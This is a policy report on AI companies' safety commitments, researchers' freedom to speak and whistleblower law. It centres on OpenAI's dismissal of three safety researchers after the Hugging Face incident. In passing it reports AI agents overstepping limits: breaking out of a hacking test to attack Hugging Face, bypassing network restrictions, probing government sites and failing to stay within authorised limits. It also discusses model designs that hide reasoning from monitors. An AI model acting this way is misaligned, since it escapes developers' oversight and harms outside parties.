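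In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering most training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions on 20 September to consult an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

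Incidents explain the timing of the training pauses better than prior commitments do. Anthropic paused about five months after it dropped its pledge, under a policy that allowed but did not require a pause. Prior commitments may have mattered more at OpenAI. In early August, it said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability, as defined in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. Having the category defined in advance probably made it easier for staff to argue for stopping.

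It is hard to tell how far OpenAI was responding to the incidents themselves and how far to outside pressure. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. By mid-September a US senator was investigating the company. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of self-restraint, because the company was reportedly responding to its own test results rather than to harm the model had done, though it was under close scrutiny then too.

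The pauses were also a smaller burden on the companies than Anthropic's old pledge might have been. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run restarted. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's highest security requirements could have meant stopping for years. The summer's events are good evidence that companies will stop risky work for a few weeks after something has gone wrong, but much weaker evidence that a company would accept a long pause to prevent a disaster.

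### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Three famous promises may not show how companies usually behave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger set. Starting in July 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour.

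OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. The average was 52% in the preprint and 54% in Wang and colleagues' published version. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, with an average score of 17%. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need to copy them to steal it.

The scores measure how much of each promise an outsider could confirm from public information, so low scores do not prove that companies broke half of their promises. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have a legitimate reason not to describe their defences in detail. The scores can also be too high, because a company may describe a practice that it follows only occasionally. A researcher deciding where to work would have had the same difficulty confirming the promises as Wang and colleagues did.

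An average score can also mislead, because a company can do well on many modest promises and still fail on the one that mattered most to its safety staff. OpenAI, for example, came first in the study even though it had let its promise of computing power lapse. That promise was not one of the eight commitments.

Voluntary commitments have some advantages over laws. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the publication Transformer, several people said the 2023 commitments were a good first step because companies could adopt them quickly and policymakers could see how possible rules worked in practice. Anthropic makes a similar claim for its own policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required large developers to publish such policies.

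These laws may outlast the promises that inspired them. But a company may be able to comply by writing a weaker framework, as with the Illinois audits.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed new commitments at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the commitments covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

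The Common Dreams article called the accord almost laughable because it left safety to the judgement of a few executives. It proposed that Congress make developers get a federal licence before selling shares to the public. The licence would include a power to halt training, which no computing contract could override. A company could then no longer decide that a pause had become too expensive.

The accord could make companies' promises easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to disclose, whereas an auditor inside a company could compare its promises with its records. But researchers and the public would learn of a broken promise only if the auditor could publish her findings.

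## Employers' control over publication, pay and speech

When an AI company breaks a safety promise, its staff are usually the first to know, and the public may find out only if one of them speaks up. Professional capture can therefore do harm by keeping staff quiet. In May 2024 a journalist revealed that OpenAI had a contract designed to keep people from speaking up.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

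When several important staff left OpenAI, former employees would not talk, so people speculated about the reasons. Kelsey Piper of Vox then obtained the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It banned them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage of Piper's report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

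Vested equity is the stake in a company that an employee has already earned by working there. Start-up staff often accept lower starting salaries in the hope that this stake will one day be worth a lot, according to Business Insider. An employment lawyer told Vox that OpenAI's threat to take it back was "egregious and unusual". Departing employees who turn down extra money for their silence are no worse off, but OpenAI was threatening to take away pay they had already earned.

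Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, had nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left in 2024. He refused to sign the company's exit documents, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI's standard letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days.

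The day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He apologised for the contracts and said he had not known about the threat but should have. Vox then published leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested he had known. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But according to an extract posted by the blogger Hasnain, Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Altman's account may be true, since people do sign documents without reading every clause, but the condition in Kwon's letter was in plain language.

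OpenAI backed down and said it would not take vested equity from anyone who refused to sign the agreement. Until then, the agreement had been more effective because it was secret. Outsiders, including researchers deciding whether to take a job at OpenAI, did not know that people who had left could lose millions by criticising the company, so they could mistake former staff's silence for contentment.

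The reversal did more for people who had left than for those who stayed. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in vested equity and another $1.5 million that will vest if she stays three more years. Under the old terms, resigning would cost her the $1.5 million, and criticising OpenAI afterwards could cost her the other $2 million. Now she can resign and criticise the company without risking the $2 million. But if she speaks out while still employed, and thinks there is a 30% chance she will be fired straight away, her expected loss is still 0.3 × $1.5 million = $450,000 in equity, plus the expected loss of salary.

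### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they complained that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they usually protect people who report illegal activity, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

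Confidentiality agreements can stop former employees from sharing the evidence behind their criticism, even without the ban on criticism in OpenAI's exit agreements. A former employee may be free to say that she thinks OpenAI is reckless, but if she cannot reveal the test results that led her to think so, the company can dismiss her warning as one person's opinion.

Companies have since become more tolerant of opinions. Anthropic, for example, promised not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. At OpenAI, Mikita Balesni posted in September 2026 that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. About three weeks later,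 OpenAI dismissed both of them and a third colleague, for reasons all three dispute.

Someone bound by the exit agreement would have been unlikely to criticize a company publicly like this. But such criticism depends on the company's permission, and a company can change its policy on speech as easily as Anthropic changed its policy on pauses.

### Review before publication

Companies can also control what their current researchers publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that from around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish and post online.

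A former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer not to name him for fear of retaliation, described the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything that might make the company look bad. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was sound. The process affected which projects people took on, he said, since few wanted to spend months on a paper they might not be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

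Companies have good reasons to review papers, because a paper could reveal a trade secret or show criminals how to misuse a model. Navaie would let researchers withhold some material for these reasons. But neither reason justifies an easier review for papers with favorable findings.

A company that approves reassuring studies for publication more often than worrying ones can mislead the public even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose its researchers complete 40 equally good studies, of which 20 find that its models are safer than expected and 20 find that they are more dangerous. If reviewers approve 90% of the reassuring studies and 50% of the worrying ones, the company publishes 18 reassuring papers and 10 worrying ones. About 64% of its papers are then reassuring, compared with half of its studies.

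Suppose researchers learn from this and stop doing half of the studies they expect to be worrying. They complete 10 instead of 20, and reviewers approve 5. The share of reassuring papers rises to 18 out of 23, or 78%, even though the reviewers are no stricter and nobody has falsified a result.

Outside experts could not detect this by checking the papers, because the papers would all be correct. But an AI company could add each safety study to a dated public list when it begins, with sensitive details removed, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. The list would reveal the 10 worrying studies that reviewers blocked in the first case, but not the 10 that researchers never started in the second.

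The evidence about OpenAI's review comes from unnamed former staff, who may have been unlucky or may resent OpenAI, and it covers only one company. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing how many papers its reviewers blocked or changed, and why.

### Shares and grants

Pay tied to an AI company's success gives its researchers a reason to want good news, even if the company never threatens them. Until its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI mainly paid staff in "profit participation units", which entitled them to a share of profits up to a limit. In January 2026 it switched to ordinary stock units, according to the National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). These have no such limit, so employees can keep gaining as OpenAI grows. Anthropic gives staff stock options and, increasingly for later hires, stock units.

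In April 2026 OpenAI was preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public and had just raised money at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026). Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares too. A researcher who owned $2 million of OpenAI stock and published a flaw that cut the company's value by 5% would lose $100,000. Shareholders together would lose about $43 billion, so the pressure not to publish would probably come more from her managers and colleagues than from her own finances.

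A public offering could worsen this conflict of interest just before the sale, when bad news might sharply lower the share price, but ease it afterwards, when staff could sell their shares easily. A company that wanted independent judgement from its safety researchers could have them sell on a fixed schedule, or pay them in cash. They would still depend on the company for their jobs, but would have less reason to worry about its share price.

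Outside the companies, many non-profits rely on donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, because federal agencies fund little research on alignment. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, by Transformer's count. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. These donors do not sell AI, so their grants give researchers less reason to describe a product too favorably. But people in the field often know one another well. METR's founder and several of its researchers previously worked at leading AI companies, and many safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners who work at one.

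Funders can influence which questions researchers study without influencing their answers. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, observed that some academics had embraced the subject because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Academics' and funders' interest might still be a sensible response to a promising field. Companies also do not all favour the same agenda, as Google DeepMind later cut back some of its interpretability work.

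### Has anyone's judgement changed?

All of this evidence shows that AI companies can pressure researchers, and some of it shows that the pressure changes what researchers do. Former OpenAI staff kept quiet, and researchers reportedly avoided projects they might not be able to publish. But someone who keeps quiet to protect $2 million may still believe the company is dangerous. It is harder to show that researchers have come to think their employer's models are safer than they are.

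Comparing the opinions of company researchers and academics would not show whether pay affects researchers' judgment, because company researchers might also be more optimistic if pessimists do not apply for the jobs. A better test would give the same safety results to two randomly chosen groups of researchers, tell one group that the model belonged to their own employer, and ask both how risky it was. The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat did something similar with real money at stake, and found that the same auditors reported less honestly on plants that had hired them. That makes it reasonable to worry about AI researchers too, although the auditors may have knowingly filed false reports rather than misjudged the pollution.

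Independence from companies does not guarantee good judgement either. Transformer quotes a paper on research into "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to the paper, researchers who are worried about AI may read too much into evidence of "rogue" behaviour, and a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers claiming to find it. This bias would make companies' products look worse.

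Safety researchers also have good reasons to work at AI companies despite the pressure. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. An employee may notice a danger months before release, when it is easiest to fix, and know which manager to persuade. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter were worth listening to partly because they had seen the work from inside.

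These advantages vary from job to job. Some company researchers told Transformer that they had little more access to models than academics did. And the public benefits from an employee's knowledge only if she can use it to change a company decision or to warn someone outside the company. One law in force and one proposed law deal with her right to give that warning.

### What the law protects

In 2025 the California Legislature passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers among some staff of companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would cover far more people.

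| | SB 53 (California law) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may warn | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| About what | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI |
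| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | A regulator, the US attorney general, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act |
| What a court can order | An end to the retaliation, payment of legal fees, and other remedies in state law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

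Neither protects an employee who goes to a journalist or posts her concerns online.

### SB 53's high threshold

SB 53 goes further than earlier California law, which protected employees who reported violations of the law but not those who reported a legal danger. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

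This is a lot to expect an employee to predict. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths might not count, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either. New York, by contrast, protects workers who report a serious danger to even one person.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in June 2026 that agents in a hacking test might break out and attack another company, as they did to Hugging Face in July. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three causes of catastrophe that SB 53 covers, but to be protected for reporting the danger, she would have needed reasonable cause to think it could injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a software company could easily fall short of that. She would have had a stronger claim to protection if OpenAI was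 also violating its published safety framework, because the law requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks and lets any employee report a violation.

The law also doesn't make clear who counts as a covered employee. Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights if it leads to a loss of property, so LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security. On a narrower reading, it might include only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and an employee who guesses wrong could lose her job without a claim under this part of the law. The law doesn't cover contractors at all unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees, even though companies often use them to test models.

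Employees who do qualify have strong procedural rights. An employee who sues must show that her warning was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to either, and she denies the reason it gave. SB 53's burden of proof would suit such a dispute, but her concerns probably did not involve a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

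SB 53 also bans developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. An exit agreement could no longer stop such an employee from going to the attorney general, though it could still stop her from going to the press. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done in response, and share the reports with their directors every quarter, except that they need not share a report with a director accused in it.

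The penalties are much weaker. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in within 11 minutes. A successful lawsuit would cost the company more, but the employee would have to bring one. LawAI adds that the law, unlike the European Union's whistleblower directive, does not protect her relatives. In the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI, a company could pressure her through her husband's job.

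Even a protected warning may achieve little, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a dangerous plan is legal. Californians also cannot obtain employees' reports under the state's public records law, though from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employees, only separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing. Federal civil servants, however, have long been able to report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, would extend a similar right to people who work on AI. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and employers could not use a contract to take the right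 away or to force a dispute into private arbitration.

The employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face would have a better claim under this bill than under SB 53. But the bill protects her only if she reasonably believes that the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, and OpenAI could argue that it had responded by running the test in an isolated environment. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that supports the bill, recommends that Congress delete the phrase because it has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law and gives employers a ready defence. The employee would have to prove only that it was reasonable to think the response was inadequate, not that it actually was, so the problem is smaller than the analysis suggests. But she would still be risking her job without knowing how a court would interpret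 the phrase.

Pay in shares complicates back pay too. Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses a researcher who earns $400,000 a year in salary and $1.2 million in stock, and she wins her case a year later, having lost $1.6 million. Double back pay would give her $3.2 million if it includes stock, but only $800,000 if it covers salary alone, which is half her loss unless the court awards the rest as damages. Gitau and colleagues report that the law on unvested equity is unsettled, and ask Congress to mention equity explicitly. They would also protect immigration status, since a foreign researcher who loses her job may lose her right to stay in the country.

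Outside evaluators are a more serious omission. A researcher at a non-profit may test a company's model before release without being its employee or contractor. If she discovers that the company reported only its best results and tells a regulator, the bill does not clearly prohibit the company from retaliating, for instance by ending her access to its models. SB 53 also omits outside evaluators.

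A similar gap weakened the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed. The act protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors. Even without Grassley's bill, the law might protect a safety researcher at a publicly traded AI company who reported that the company had deceived investors about a dangerous model.

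The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In June he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still negotiating the defence bill's contents at the start of December.

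If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. This need not hurt the bill's chances, since four of the seven senators BillTrack50 lists as sponsors are Democrats.

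## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers known for speaking out. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they did nothing wrong, and Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them for pressing it on safety. OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. But the case shows that staff risk dismissal when their work includes talking to outside evaluators and the rules for doing so are in dispute.

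### METR's investigation and the search for a leak

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, joined them. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. METR published its report on 26 August.

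*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. The company later cited METR's and Redwood's work when Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked about the attack, according to a follow-up letter from his office.

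Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a "chain of thought" that people can check for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve the ability to check it. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist and METR's contractor on the Hugging Face investigation, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI, helped write a similar one, and discussed that one with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

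On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information.

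### The dismissals, the letter and the reply

In September, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Journal first reported the story.

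On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, in which they denied leaking to The Information. According to Financial Express, they also wrote that OpenAI had been developing its policies in real time during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts.

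They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes another request, for clear rules on working with safety groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to keep models open to monitoring, and said they were completing contracts with outside assessors. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was.

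### What each side says

Neither side disputes that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that some of the three researchers used disappearing messages. The three give different accounts of why they lost their jobs, and OpenAI has said little about any individual researcher.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; his use of disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
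| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups; his use of disappearing messages | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same as for Korbak |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni described his exit call. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" in late October. OpenAI has not said publicly which rule each person broke, or whether any secret reached anyone unauthorized. By Wang's account, her case has little in common with the other two, so evidence against one of the three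 would not show that OpenAI was right to dismiss the others.

### How strong is the evidence of a pretext?

All three had publicly criticised OpenAI or warned about the dangers of AI shortly before they lost their jobs. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Investigators looking for a leak would naturally start with the employees who talked most to outside researchers, and those employees are also likely to be outspoken about safety. OpenAI might therefore have dismissed outspoken people even if it cared only about its secrets.

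OpenAI's vagueness is also weak evidence of a pretext, because an employer with a good case may keep quiet on its lawyers' advice. Suppose an observer first thinks a pretext and a genuine breach equally likely. She expects a company to be this vague 95% of the time if its reason is a pretext and 80% of the time if the breach is genuine. The probability she gives to a pretext should then rise from 50% to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

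Knowing how OpenAI treated other employees would be much more informative. Its investigators questioned others besides the three, and Korbak says using disappearing messages is a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If colleagues who never criticised the company messaged outsiders in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would seem much less credible. OpenAI could let an independent reviewer make this comparison without publishing anyone's messages.

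It is also possible that OpenAI neither retaliated nor had good grounds for the dismissals. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the cause was "just a badly executed investigation", mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. Tired investigators who had failed to find a leaker could have read too much into a privacy setting.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the superalignment team, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. The safety executive in the disputed January 2026 dismissal had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT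 would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. This account comes from Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a campaign group's summary of another Journal report.

These disputes make it somewhat more plausible that OpenAI retaliated in October, but no independent party has established what happened in any of them. Aschenbrenner, at least, says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, so outsiders could argue about whether sharing the document was serious. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation made OpenAI look worse, and that the experience may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals.

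### Congress, California and the new evaluators

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

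The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". This is accurate if it means they raised concerns with people inside the company who could act on them. But all three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside, so by their own account they were not whistleblowers in the sense of revealing a company's secrets to warn the public.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is true, internal warnings were not enough, and OpenAI had good reason to make it easier for staff to speak to evaluators.

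Casar's letter could not compel OpenAI to answer. But *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that his party will gain subpoena power when it takes control of the House and Senate on 3 January 2027. A committee could then subpoena the investigation's files.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and obstructed his inquiries, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that he appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face attack rather than the dismissals, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued. But when a state struggles to get documents from a company,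 it has more need of employees who feel able to talk.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The dismissed researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

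The dismissals may still have made this access less useful by frightening staff. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account in public. An anonymous survey by an outside organisation would be better evidence.

### OpenAI's interest in secrecy

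OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control what its staff share. A competitor who learns that a new model design works can copy it without paying for the experiments that failed. The company also had reason to worry about spies because, according to Free Press Journal, authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms.

Secrecy can even help safety. Pachocki worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people cannot monitor, and a leak showing that such a design works well could start one. Greenblatt and Balesni wanted to prevent the same race by getting companies to agree not to build these models. Secrecy conflicts with that approach, because companies can hardly agree to avoid a type of design without discussing it.

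### Which duties conflicted?

The ACM code's duties to report danger and to keep confidences could conflict in Korbak's case, because METR might need information that OpenAI wanted to protect. But by the researchers' account, they helped outsiders without revealing any secrets, so they did not have to break one duty to fulfil the other. If OpenAI is right that they mishandled sensitive information, the code might excuse them only if that information was evidence of a breach and they took it to "appropriate authorities".

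METR has a good claim to be an appropriate authority on the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had invited it to investigate. Greenblatt's position was less clear because he was a METR contractor who was also campaigning for an agreement on model designs. Korbak could be doing his job by messaging him about the agents' logs, but could commit a serious breach by messaging him about Astra's design the same afternoon. The code gives no guidance on someone with both roles.

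Disappearing messages create a similar difficulty. They protect confidential information if someone steals a phone, but they also delete messages that could show whether the phone's owner kept the company's secrets. Those messages might have cleared the three researchers, if they are telling the truth.

### Would SB 53 protect a warning to METR?

California's SB 53 probably would not protect an employee who disclosed a danger to METR. The law does not protect reports to a private evaluator, even one that works in the company's offices.

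The concerns that Korbak and Balesni raised inside OpenAI have a better chance of qualifying. Even if the law covers their jobs, its high threshold could be an obstacle, because losing the ability to read models' reasoning makes many accidents more likely but doesn't point to any particular one. If they met that threshold and showed that their warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its own reasons, and could not do so by citing an unexplained breach of trust.

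An employee who notices a danger while working with METR is therefore safer reporting it to the attorney general than to METR, even though METR is more likely to understand the problem quickly. Legislators could fix this by protecting disclosures to any evaluator that the state has approved or that has a formal agreement with the developer. This limit would prevent someone from claiming protection for a leak to a friend by calling the friend an evaluator.

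### A rule for sharing information with evaluators

A workable rule would begin with what staff may share. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes one model, Anthropic's October agreement with METR. Six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR unless it is in an excluded category, which is easier to follow than a rule that requires permission for everything else.

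Excluding architecture is understandable, but it could hide what worried Balesni. A company could let evaluators measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, while keeping the design secret. If measurements were not enough, one or two evaluators could inspect the design on the company's premises.

The rule would also name an approved channel. A shared Slack channel that managers can read is fine for questions about log files, but an employee who thinks her manager has hidden a failed test needs to talk privately. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

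Private conversations still need a record, in case the company later suspects a leak. The evaluator could keep notes, and an independent person could inspect them if the company gave written grounds for suspicion. Staff would have to turn off disappearing messages for this work. The company would then have less reason to search their personal phones, and an innocent employee could use the record to clear herself.

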